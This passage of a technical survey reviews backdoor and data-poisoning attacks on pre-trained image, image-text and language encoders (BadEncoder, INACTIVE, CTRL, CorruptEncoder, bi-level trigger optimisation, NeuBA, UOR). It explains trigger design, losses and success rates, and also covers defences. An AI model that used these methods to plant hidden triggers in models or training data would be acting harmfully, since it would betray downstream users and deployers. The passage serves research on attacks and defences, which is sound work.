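Jia and colleagues think their attack works better than the latent backdoor because it optimises the encoder directly, while the latent backdoor trains a classifier built on top of the encoder. Controlling the weights cannot fully explain the difference, since Yao's attacker also controlled them and still did poorly with random patterns.

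### INACTIVE and less visible triggers

A person can easily see a white square, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace it with something fainter in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They first used Jia's method with four less visible triggers from earlier work, including two photo filters. On the same six pairs of datasets, the average success rates were only between 10.9% and 29.3%.

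They attribute this to contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give altered copies of an image the same representation, including copies with changes in colour and brightness. A faint trigger often resembles such a change, so the encoder has already learned to ignore it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues support this by proving that if an encoder gives all altered copies of an image exactly the same representation, none of those alterations can serve as a trigger. An attacker who changes the encoder's weights can break that property, so the theorem helps explain why these triggers are difficult to plant but does not rule them out.

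Their own attack, INACTIVE, trains a small network that changes each image differently. The network is trained to bring the image's representation close to the reference's, keep the picture looking the same, and make its colours differ from those of the copies used in contrastive learning. The attacker alternates between training this network and training the encoder with Jia's three losses. Jia and colleagues had left this joint optimisation for later.

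On the six pairs of datasets, INACTIVE's average success rate was 99.09%, and average clean accuracy was 73.10%, compared with 72.96% for encoders without a backdoor. On CLIP, INACTIVE had a success rate of 99.95% and clean accuracy of 68.98%, compared with 99.99% and 70.27% for BadEncoder. The structural similarity between clean and triggered images, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.98 for INACTIVE and 0.28 for BadEncoder's white square. BadEncoder's accuracy and success rate exactly match Jia's results for SVHN, so the CLIP comparison seems to cover only that dataset.

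The 0.28 probably exaggerates how visible the square is. Jia's square covered 5% of the picture on CLIP. Even if it turned black pixels white, the mean squared error would be at most 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, another measure of how close two pictures are, would be at least 13 decibels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 9.98 decibels, so they must have used a larger square or measured brightness differently. On small images, with encoders trained on CIFAR-10, they found similarities of 0.96 for INACTIVE and 0.84 for the square, so INACTIVE is still less visible, but by a much smaller margin.

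People also had trouble spotting the changes. In the inspection study in the supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, INACTIVE had a fooling rate of 49.5%, compared with 4.9% for an attack with a visible patch. Slight colour changes could still reveal an image altered by INACTIVE.

The search that Jia's attacker could skip became essential when the trigger was faint. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained only the encoder, and not the trigger network, to match the reference, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.58% to 10.22%. They do not report how well the finished triggers work on an unaltered encoder, so it is unclear how much of INACTIVE's success comes from the altered weights.

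INACTIVE's less visible trigger is also less convenient, because the attacker has to run the trigger network on every image, while BadEncoder's white square could be a sticker. Researchers continue to study both kinds. *DSBA* also generates its triggers dynamically, and *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detection, uses BadEncoder with its white square as a test case.

### Attacks on an untouched encoder

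If an attacker can compute a different change for every image, they may not need to alter the encoder at all. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, assume that the attacker and the user have downloaded the same honest encoder. The attacker picks any picture *r*, which they call the threat image, and trains a network *G* to add a faint perturbation *G(x)* to each image *x*. The main loss is

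||*f₀(x + G(x)) − f₀(r)*||.

This has the same purpose as *L₀*, but the attacker changes the input and leaves the encoder fixed. Every clean image keeps its representation, which automatically achieves the purposes of *L₁* and *L₂*. The user's clean accuracy therefore cannot fall, and inspecting the encoder's weights could not reveal the attack.

Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders with three datasets for the attacker's images and three for the user's task. In seven of the nine combinations, the average success rate was above 93%, and the lowest average was 60.8%. With CLIP's encoder, the averages for the three tasks ranged from 89.1% to 99.7%.

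By Lei's measure, an attack succeeds if the perturbed image gets the same label as the threat image, whatever that label is. Jia's attack must produce one particular label. The truck picture with a success rate of 0.23% might have counted as a success by Lei's measure, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

The paper calls its attack the first targeted one on pre-trained encoders, but *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) had already matched perturbed inputs to an attacker-chosen target to affect unknown downstream tasks.

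In Lei's experiments, the attack's success also depended on how closeness was measured. With cosine similarity instead of distance, the success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 100% for three of six encoders but fell to 0%, 0% and 10.92% for the others. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the representations, so their lengths can still differ, and a trained classifier can respond to length. Jia's attack also left the lengths unconstrained and still succeeded, so this does not always cause failure.

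Tampering with the encoder mainly gives the attacker a simple trigger that works on almost any image. When Lei and colleagues used one shared perturbation for all images, it succeeded on average 34.9%, 76.1% and 9.1% of the time on the three tasks, compared with over 99.9% for perturbations made separately for each image. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 99.88% across encoders and tasks. BadEncoder's white square needed no calculation for new images. With a good reference image, it succeeded at least 95% of the time in the main tests on six pairs of datasets, but only 84.8% of the time on house numbers when the attacker's unlabelled images were pictures of food.

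A shared perturbation can do better if the attacker knows the user's labels. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP to compute a single perturbation and tested it on 85 other models without altering any of them. The success rate was up to 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. The attacker needs no access to the victim's model or training data, but must know the name of every label. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also looks for one perturbation that works across inputs, models and tasks. An attacker can therefore find a universal pattern without tampering with a model, but cannot choose the pattern.

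Controlling the representation also gives less control over the output when the downstream model writes text. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) perturbed images to match the representation of a sentence, again without altering the encoder. The zero-shot classifier chose the target every time, but two captioning models produced a caption close to the target for only 44.0% and 55.7% of the images. CLIP places images and text in separate regions, and captioning models usually learn from images. Keeping the perturbed images closer to the image region raised the rates to 57.4% and 64.9%. A caption counted as successful if the target ranked among the ten closest of 1,000 classes, so even these figures can include fairly loose matches.

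JPEG compression can also weaken faint perturbations. With another encoder, it lowered GapAttack's best captioning result from 56% to 35%. A solid white square might survive compression better, but Jia and colleagues did not test this.

Retraining the encoder may affect the two kinds of attack differently. An attack on an untouched encoder has no planted weights for the user to erase, and it keeps working if the representations stay similar. Lei and colleagues still had average success rates between 84.3% and 100% after users had fine-tuned six of the encoders for STL-10. They attribute this to how little the encoders' weights changed. Jia and colleagues kept the encoder fixed in all their tests, so their results do not show whether the white square would still work after similar fine-tuning.

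## Poisoning unlabelled data, from fixed triggers to optimised ones

Jia's attacker set the encoder's weights directly. A weaker attacker can only add or change a small share of the data that someone else uses to train the encoder. This data affects the final label only through two training runs, one that produces the encoder and one in which the user trains a downstream classifier on top of it. The data for the first run usually has no labels, so the attacker cannot mislabel images as Gu and colleagues did. The training method itself has to create any link between the trigger and the target class.

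### Alignment and spreading

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it at random, flipping or blurring it, or changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar representations, which researchers call alignment, and to spread the representations of different images apart, which they call uniformity.

SimCLR, a widely used method, combines both pressures in one loss. Let *a* and *b* be the representations of two copies of one image, *c* those of other images in the same batch, and *s* cosine similarity. The loss for *a* is

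−log( exp(*s(a, b)*/*τ*) / [exp(*s(a, b)*/*τ*) + Σ_c exp(*s(a, c)*/*τ*)] ),

where the temperature *τ* sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose *τ* is 0.5, the two copies have a similarity of 0.8, and there is one other image with a similarity of 0.2. The loss is then 0.26. It falls to 0.18 if the copies become identical, and to 0.13 if they stay as they are but the other image moves away to −0.2.

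MoCo also compares each image with others. BYOL and SimSiam compare only copies of the same image and use other means to stop the encoder from giving every image the same representation. SimSiam, for instance, holds one side of each comparison fixed while it adjusts the other.

Training that aligns the representations of two copies of a triggered image can tie the trigger to the image's class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, model the representation of a triggered truck image as a mixture of (1 − *α*) parts truck and *α* parts trigger. The product of the two copies' representations therefore includes terms that grow as the trigger's direction approaches the truck's.

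With cosine similarity, this pressure arises only if the two copies contain different mixtures. If both are half truck and half trigger, their similarity is already 1, whatever the two directions are. But suppose cropping leaves one copy with 0.8 parts truck and 0.2 parts trigger, and the other with the reverse. If the truck and trigger directions are perpendicular, the similarity is 0.47. The attacker wants the encoder to raise it to 1 by giving truck and trigger the same direction, but the encoder can also do so by ignoring the trigger.

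Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that training pushes the representations of different images apart, including poisoned images that share a trigger, which works against the attacker. Suppose each poisoned image's representation has length 1, with a shared trigger part of length 0.6 and a part of its own that is perpendicular to the other images' own parts. Any two representations then have a similarity of 0.36. Halving the trigger part lowers the similarity to 0.09, so one easy way to spread the images out is to make their representations depend less on the trigger.

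The alterations also weaken triggers. A crop can remove a patch, and blurring can erase a fine pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that encoders learn to ignore faint triggers that resemble these alterations, even when the attacker controls the weights.

### Captions in place of labels

Image captions give the attacker something close to a label. A model such as CLIP aligns each image with its own caption and separates it from other captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put a small patch on many different images and paired them with captions about the target class. The images had little in common except the patch, so the patch was the best clue to the caption.

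Training could also fit these pairs by changing how the text encoder represents the captions, leaving the image encoder unharmed. Carlini and Terzis therefore used varied captions, because changing the response to one patch is simpler than changing the representation of every caption.

Poisoning 300 of 3 million pairs (0.01%) gave an attack success rate of about 50% on zero-shot classifiers. This is far above chance, since the target was one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Two images with the patch had a typical similarity of 0.78, versus about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

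The number of poisoned pairs seemed to matter more than their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger models were also easier to attack: the attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters but always worked on one with 30 million. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test datasets as large as CLIP's, so it is unclear how far either trend continues.

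Sometimes the zero-shot classifier had the backdoor but a linear classifier trained on the same encoder did not. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why. One possible reason is that the poisoned pairs tie the patch to captions, and a zero-shot classifier uses captions to represent its classes. The linear classifier learns its classes from clean images, which CLIP places in a different region from text.

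### A fixed patch on unlabelled images

Without captions, the attacker needs another way to link the trigger to the target class. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, pasted the trigger, a coloured patch, onto images of the target class. They poisoned about 650 images in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These made up 0.5% of the data but half of the target class.

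They counted false positives, the images of other classes that a linear classifier assigned to the target class. The test set had 4,950 images of other classes. Across ten target classes, adding the patch produced an average of 461 false positives (9%) with MoCo, 830 (17%) with a method called MSF and 1,442 (29%) with BYOL. On clean encoders, the same patch produced at most 23. The backdoor was therefore real but unreliable. With BYOL, the count ranged from 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner to 3,682 when it was a gas mask.

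The link seems to form mainly when both copies of a poisoned image show the patch, rather than when only one does. When Saha and colleagues allowed the patch in only one copy, false positives with MoCo fell from 461 to 52. They think the patch works because it looks almost the same in both copies, which makes it easy to learn, and because it appears only alongside the target class. The result also fits the mixture model, because if both copies show the object and only one shows the patch, the encoder can match them by ignoring the patch.

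The attack had little effect on methods that do not align altered copies of an image. With Jigsaw, which learns by reassembling shuffled pieces of an image, and RotNet, which learns by predicting an image's rotation, the patch produced about 60 false positives, compared with just under 50 on clean encoders. These older methods also produce much weaker encoders. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, had high clean accuracy but only 82 false positives. The researchers fully fine-tuned those encoders, though, so either the learning method or the fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor.

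### CTRL and a pattern that covers the whole image

Li and colleagues chose a trigger that is harder to crop out. Their attack, CTRL, adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole image by slightly strengthening certain frequencies in its colours. As in Saha's attack, the poisoned images belong to the target class.

Their analysis implies that such a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak. Under assumptions about how well the encoder aligns and spreads its representations, the average similarity between a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the target class is at least

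*α* − *ε*/(2(1 − *α*)),

where *ε* is a small number. With *ε* = 0.2, this lower bound is about 0 for *α* = 0.1, 0.3 for *α* = 0.5 and −0.1 for *α* = 0.9. A weak trigger hardly moves the image, and a very strong one drowns out the features of the target class, so triggered images form a group of their own. Li and colleagues observed the same rise and fall. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of target-class images among a triggered image's nearest neighbours went from 0 to 100% and back to 0, and the attack success rate followed with some delay.

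With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and SimCLR as the training method, CTRL's success rate was 85.3%. Other researchers measured much lower rates. Sun and colleagues got 32.2%, which they attribute to better training by their victim, whose clean accuracy was about 90% instead of 80%. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, got 22.0% when the victim's alterations included blurring and 81.1% when the blurring was removed. A fixed trigger's success thus depends heavily on training details that the attacker cannot control.

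Li and colleagues also tested the case where the user fine-tunes the whole model. The backdoor largely survived, with its success rate falling from 86.3% to 71.7%. However, the encoder's training and the user's task both used CIFAR-10, as in Pang's test of the latent backdoor. In another test, the encoder was trained on CIFAR-100 and the classifier on CIFAR-10, and the trigger lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%. When the user's task did not include the target class, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as "bus" or "train" for a target of "truck".

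### CorruptEncoder and the random crop

The attacker can also exploit random cropping. CorruptEncoder, the attack in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), cuts an object of the target class out of its picture and pastes it into an unrelated scene, with the trigger elsewhere in that scene. If one random crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger, alignment directly pulls their representations together. In the mixture model, one copy is all object and the other all trigger. Unlike in Saha's test with the patch in one copy, the two crops share no object that the encoder could match instead.

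For square crops of side *s*, let *p₁(s)* be the probability that a crop shows only the object and *p₂(s)* the probability that it shows the trigger but no part of the object. Since the two crops are independent, the chance of a useful pair is the average of

*p₁(s)* × *p₂(s)*

over all crop sizes. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, for example, 6% of pairs have the object first and the trigger second, and another 6% have them the other way round. Zhang, Liu and colleagues worked out which arrangement of the scene maximises this average, and the measured success rate peaked at the arrangement they had predicted.

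The attack needed three reference inputs, while Saha's and Li's attacks had 650 in the same comparison. Each attack poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, and the user trained a linear classifier.

| User's task | Attack success rate, fixed patch | Attack success rate, CTRL | Attack success rate, CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 5.5% | 28.8% | 96.2% |
| Another 100 ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 20.5% | 89.9% |
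| Flowers | 1% | 18% | 89% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 35.4% | 72.1% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. As with BadEncoder, the attack depends on the user's classifier labelling the reference inputs correctly, and using more reference inputs raised the success rate. On the second task, a version with extra images that link the reference inputs to the rest of their class reached a success rate of 97.8%.

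These rates may not last through a longer training run. When Chen and colleagues repeated the improved version of the attack, its success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs but often declined afterwards. By the end of training it was between 20.4% and 55.1%, depending on the training method. The researchers suspect that spreading gradually weakens the link between trigger and class.

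### Bi-Level Trigger Optimization

CTRL and CorruptEncoder rely on the attacker's understanding of contrastive learning. Sun and colleagues instead simulate the victim's training and search for a trigger that works under it. A generator network *g* produces a different trigger for each image, a faint change to the whole image that alters no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

The search is a nested optimisation like the one Xi and colleagues set up for graphs. Let *x* be a clean image, *r* a reference input, and *t₁* and *t₂* random alterations such as crops. The inner problem trains a surrogate encoder:

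*θ_g* minimises the contrastive loss over the clean images and the poisoned images *g(r)*.

The outer problem moves triggered images of all classes towards the target class:

maximise the average of *s(f_θ(t₁(g(x))), f_θ(t₂(r)))* over *g*, where *θ* = *θ_g*.

The inner loss includes the trigger, unlike Xi's retention loss as printed. Because the outer objective includes the alterations, the search favours triggers that survive them.

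Like Xi and colleagues, Sun and colleagues alternate between the two levels. They train the surrogate for some steps on the current poisoned data, then hold its weights fixed and update the generator's weights *ψ* by

*ψ* ← *ψ* + *η* ∇_ψ *s(f_θ(t₁(g(x))), f_θ(t₂(r)))*,

where *η* is the step size. The plus sign is necessary because the attacker wants the similarity to rise. The algorithm printed in the paper has a minus sign, which would drive triggered images away from the target class and is presumably a slip. Sun and colleagues also restart the surrogate from fresh weights at intervals, so that the search does not settle on a trigger that suits only one encoder.

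The gradient in this update treats *θ* as a constant, so it includes the trigger's effect on the image but not its effect on what the encoder will learn, which Xi's look-ahead step was meant to capture. This takes less computation, but the search can settle on a different trigger. Suppose training on a trigger *g*, here a single number, gives the weight *θ* = 0.5*g*, and the attacker wants to minimise (*θ* + *g* − 1)²/2 + *g*²/2, where the last term keeps the trigger small. Alternating updates with *θ* held fixed settle at *g* = 0.40. Taking the effect on training into account gives a stronger trigger, 0.46, because increasing *g* also increases *θ*, which further reduces the first term. Despite its name, the method therefore searches for a trigger that an encoder trained on the current poison already places near the target class, rather than directly for the trigger that would most influence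 what the encoder learns.

Both levels, the inner training and the outer search, still raised the attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the rate was 91.3% for the full method, 72.0% without the inner training and 12.8% without the outer search. With SimSiam, removing the inner training lowered it from 84.6% to 17.4%.

### Results at 1% poisoning

Sun and colleagues compared their trigger with the fixed patch and CTRL, poisoning 1% of the training data each time. The attacker always used SimSiam for the surrogate.

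| Training data and victim's method | Attack success rate, fixed patch | Attack success rate, CTRL | Attack success rate, optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 20.8% | 32.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 17.0% | 23.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 12.9% | 34.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 33.6% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 41.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SimSiam | 10.2% | 65.0% | 86.2% |
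| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 6.2% | 46.6% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 13.9% | 43.2% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-100, SimSiam | 13.1% | 35.6% | 98.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The trigger carried over well to training methods the attacker had not simulated. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it worked better on SimCLR and BYOL than on SimSiam, the method the attacker had simulated. The choice of surrogate method mattered, since a BYOL surrogate gave success rates of only 72% to 76% on CIFAR-10.

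Blurring had almost no effect on the optimised trigger. When the victim added blurring to the usual alterations on ImageNet-100, with SimSiam, CTRL's success rate dropped from 35.6% to 1.0%, while the optimised trigger's went from 98.6% to 99.1%. The attacker's simulation had already included blurring, so this result does not show how well the trigger would work against an alteration missing from the simulation.

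The victim's architecture mattered little among convolutional networks. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, the attack's success rates on eight of them ranged from 86.8% to 93.4%. The attack transferred less well to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 82.7% of the time against the transformer and 96.5% of the time against a ResNet-34.

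Sun and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 to imitate a victim whose data the attacker has mostly not seen. The success rate stayed between 91.3% and 99.4% as CIFAR-10's share varied from 100% to 1%. When the encoder had learned from CIFAR-10 and the user's task was STL-10, the rate was between 87.6% and 96.2%. However, the target class, truck, is also one of STL-10's labels.

Two of the paper's supplementary tables seem to have their figures swapped, since one gives a success rate of 90.9% for MoCo without any backdoor. If so, the optimised trigger succeeded 81.9% of the time with MoCo, compared with 26.8% for CTRL, and success with SimCLR rose from 90.9% to 96.8% as the temperature increased from 0.1 to 0.8. A higher temperature weakens the pressure to separate the most similar images, so this rise is consistent with the idea that spreading works against a backdoor.

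The attacker is meant to know nothing about the victim's data, but in the main tests the reference inputs came from the victim's own training set. A poisoning rate of 1% also covers a different share of the target class in each dataset. In CIFAR-10, it covers 500 of the 5,000 truck images. In the other two datasets, it covers practically the whole class: all 500 apple images in CIFAR-100 and about 1,300 nautilus images in ImageNet-100. The encoder therefore saw practically no image of those classes without the trigger, which must have made the trigger and the class easier to confuse.

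### How much the poisoned data contributes

A trigger fitted to a surrogate may also work on an encoder that nobody has poisoned. When Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the optimised trigger succeeded about 99% of the time on poisoned encoders and between 80% and 90% of the time on clean ones. Most of its success came from a pattern that encoders in general place near the target class, rather than from the poison. The pattern is much like the perturbations that Lei's and Xu's attackers use without tampering with a model.

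The poisoned data did remove most of the remaining failures. With MoCo, they fell from 14.0% of triggered images to 0.9%. The poisoning made a larger difference on ImageNet-100, where the attack's success rate was 31% or less with clean encoders and poisoning raised it by 23 to 47 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues report success rates close to chance for encoders without a backdoor, but do not say which trigger they used to measure them. A search that ignores the trigger's effect on training could easily produce the kind of pattern Chen and colleagues describe. The 72.0% success rate without the inner training also supports this possibility.

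The final success rates also differ. On ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues measured 31.6% to 77.6% for the optimised trigger, compared with Sun's 96% to 99.8%. Chen's attacker poisoned about 650 images instead of 1,300, so about half of the target class stayed clean. The encoder and target class also differed, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a 2026 review, credits nested optimisation with a large improvement in success rates. Sun's own comparison supports this, but Chen's clean-encoder test suggests that on small images much of the improvement comes from the trigger rather than the backdoor.

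### Suppressing the rest of the image

Chen and colleagues also explain why fixed triggers fail so often. Let *u* be the direction of the target class. The representation of a triggered panda has a part of length *α* along *u* and a part *v* perpendicular to it, and its cosine similarity to the target is

*α* / √(*α*² + ||*v*||²).

If *α* is 0.6 and the panda's features give *v* a length of 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking *v* to 0.3 raises the similarity to 0.89, even though the response to the trigger, *α*, is unchanged. An attacker who controls the weights can train the encoder both to respond more strongly to the trigger and to shrink *v*. Saha's and Li's poisoned images show the trigger only on the target class, so they don't train the encoder to suppress a panda's features when the trigger is present.

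The Noisy Alignment attack puts triggered images of other classes next to reference inputs, so that random crops sometimes pair the two. Carlini and Terzis had earlier used captions to similar effect, tying a trigger on arbitrary images to the target class.

On ImageNet-100, the success rates were 84.8% with MoCo, 71.4% with BYOL, 97.1% with SimSiam and 64.8% with SimCLR. BadEncoder reached 94% to 98% in the same comparison. Poisoning can therefore be nearly as effective as controlling the encoder directly, but its success depends on the training method, which the attacker does not choose. The attack also weakened when the user's task differed more from the training data. With MoCo, its success rate was 77.1% on other ImageNet classes and 59.0% on STL-10.

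### What defences achieved

A defender can counter these attacks by changing how images are cropped. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took the two crops from nearby parts of the image, so that they rarely separated the object from the trigger. CorruptEncoder's success rate dropped from 89.9% to 0.9%, and clean accuracy from 61.2% to 56.3%. Removing random crops also stopped the attack but nearly halved the accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced Noisy Alignment's success rate from 82.3% to 0.5% by allowing only large crops, but accuracy fell by 23 points.

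Another approach is to find the poisoned images and retrain the model without them. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) did this for the fixed patch and raised accuracy on images with the patch from 38.2% to 63.7%, close to a clean model's 64.6%. The same defence worked poorly against Noisy Alignment. With MoCo, it discarded 38,710 images, of which fewer than 1% were poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time.

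Distillation trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean images. In a test with 1% poisoning, Saha and colleagues used it to reduce the patch's false positives from 1,683 to 38. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect across BadEncoder and the fixed patch, with the attack success rate falling from 80.87% to 27.51%.

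Against the optimised trigger, distillation lowered the success rate only from 90.3% to 81.1%, even with the whole clean training set. Pruning suspicious neurons lowered it to 87.6%. Adversarial training was the most effective defence Sun and colleagues tried, lowering the rate to 56.9%, but it also reduced clean accuracy by more than ten points. Chen's test may explain why distillation helped so little. If the trigger already works on 80% to 90% of images with a clean encoder, removing the backdoor from the weights cannot bring the rate much below that.

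### Victims not yet tested

In most of Sun's tests, the user froze the encoder and labelled each image according to its nearest clean neighbours. Sun reported no tests in which the user fine-tuned the whole encoder on clean data from a new task, although this kind of fine-tuning removed Yao's latent backdoor. Sun also did not test image-text models, masked autoencoders or tasks without the target class, and the largest training set had 130,000 images.

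Chen and colleagues tested their attack on image-text models. When they trained a CLIP model from scratch on 50,000 pairs, 250 of them poisoned, the attack's success rate was 93.1%. The model's clean accuracy was only 16.2%, so this is weak evidence about fully trained models. They also fine-tuned two ready-made models on poisoned data, with success rates of 99% and 100%, but did no clean training afterwards.

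Other researchers have changed the kind of input or the final task. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) puts the trigger in text, so that a search query containing it retrieves images of the target class. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) targets models that sort images into groups, where the user may never train a classifier on labelled examples.

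## Language and speech models with triggers tied to a preset representation

The attackers in the previous sections chose a target class in advance, and most of them collected examples of it. An attacker who does not know the user's task cannot do this. A downloaded language model might be used to sort email, rate reviews or flag abusive posts, and each task has its own labels.

In 2021, two research groups proposed the same method for attacking a model without knowing its final classifier. The attacker picks a vector that has no meaning in any task and trains the encoder to output it whenever a text contains the trigger. The user's classifier must assign a label to every representation, including this one, and the attacker learns which label by trying the trigger on the finished system.

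### Training towards a chosen vector

Both groups altered encoders such as BERT, a widely used language model from Google. BERT adds a special token to the start of each text, and text classifiers usually take that token's representation as their input. Let *f(x)* be this representation, *T_k(x)* the text *x* with trigger word number *k* inserted, and *v_k* the vector chosen for that trigger. The attacker wants

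*f(T_k(x)) = v_k* for any text *x*,

while clean texts keep their usual representations.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, call their version the Neuron-level Backdoor Attack, or NeuBA. They add two losses together. One measures how far *f(T_k(x))* is from *v_k*, and the other is the encoder's ordinary pre-training loss, which keeps it good at its normal work. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, use a frozen copy *f₀* of the honest encoder instead. They minimise

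||*f(T_k(x)) − v_k*||² on triggered texts and ||*f(x) − f₀(x)*||² on clean ones,

and also keep the representations of the other words close to those from *f₀*. BadEncoder needed a separate loss to stop its reference inputs from drifting. A preset vector is only a list of numbers and cannot drift, so neither of these attacks needs such a loss.

To locate the backdoor, Shen and colleagues swapped parts between a clean model and a tampered one. The tampered model still produced the preset vector with the clean model's word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input, but a clean model with the tampered embeddings did not. The backdoor was therefore in the later layers, where the special token gave unusually high attention weights to the trigger.

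### Why attackers use contrasting vectors

The user's training data contains no triggered texts, so nothing in training determines which side of the classifier's boundary *v_k* will fall on. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same tampered model again with a different random seed, the same trigger often led to a different label. An attacker with only one trigger can therefore produce only one label, which may not be the one they want.

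Suppose the user's linear classifier has two classes and labels an email as spam if *w · v + b* is positive. The attacker prepares two triggers, one tied to *v* and the other to −*v*. If *w · v* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, the two scores are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The triggers get different labels, so the attacker can produce either label. If *b* is 3 instead, the scores are 5 and 1, and the classifier labels both triggers as spam. Opposite vectors get different labels only when *w · v* is larger in absolute value than *b*, and the attacker controls neither *w* nor *b*.

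Shen and colleagues arrived at −*v* by a similar argument. Ideally, the second vector would have exactly the opposite score to the first, but that would also require reversing *b*, which the attacker cannot do, so reversing the vector is the closest option. Vectors at right angles are less helpful here, because the sign of *w · v* for one gives no information about its sign for the other. According to *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), NeuBA uses vectors at right angles.

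With more than two classes, the attacker needs at least one trigger per label. Shen and colleagues tried two arrangements. Both divide the vector into equal blocks and fill each block with 1 or −1. The first switches the blocks from −1 to 1 one at a time, so three blocks give four vectors: (−1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1). The second uses every combination of signs, so three blocks give eight vectors.

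The stepped arrangement contains only one pair of exact opposites, however many vectors it has, while the eight corners form four such pairs. The stepped vectors are also more alike. In the main experiments, neighbouring stepped vectors differed in one of eight blocks and had a cosine similarity of 0.75. The most similar corners differ in one of three blocks and have a cosine similarity of 0.33.

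### How many labels the triggers reached

Shen and colleagues planted nine stepped or eight corner triggers in BERT and measured the share of the user's labels that at least one trigger produced, averaged over ten repetitions. The table compares their results with the share expected if each trigger produced a label chosen uniformly at random, which is 1 − (1 − 1/*c*)^*n* for *c* labels and *n* triggers.

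| Task | Labels | Stepped vectors | Random landing, same number of triggers | Corner vectors | Random landing, same number of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube, about twice as many triggers | 9 | 58% | 86% | 82% | 85% |

Shen and colleagues cite the corner results as evidence that the labels occupy evenly spread regions of the output space, but this evidence is weak because the corner vectors did about as well as they would if they landed on labels at random. The stepped vectors did clearly worse than random, probably because neighbouring vectors are so similar that they often get the same label.

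Coverage limits which classes the attacker can target. With the corner vectors, an attacker who wanted one particular YouTube category would have had a trigger for it about two times in three, and would not have known whether they had one before the user trained the classifier.

Du and colleagues later found real cases of the *b* = 3 example. They planted three triggers in BERT and tested it on six two-class tasks. For each label, they took the success rate of the best trigger that produced it, or zero if there was none, and averaged the two rates. The stepped vectors scored exactly 50% on three of the six tasks, so one label was fully covered and the other not at all. The stepped arrangement for three triggers includes the all −1 and all 1 vectors, so on those tasks triggers tied to exactly opposite vectors produced the same label. The corner vectors also scored exactly 50% on three tasks.

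Their own method, UOR, learns the vectors during training. It treats clean texts and the texts with each trigger as separate groups, and uses a contrastive loss to pull each group together and push the groups apart. A second version also searches for trigger words that suit this loss. The next table gives the share of labels for which at least one trigger succeeded at least 90% of the time. The first three tasks had six triggers and the last two had 15.

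| Task | Labels | NeuBA | Stepped | Corners | Learned vectors | Learned vectors, searched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Yelp | 5 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Yahoo | 10 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0% | 21% | 21% | 50% | 64% |

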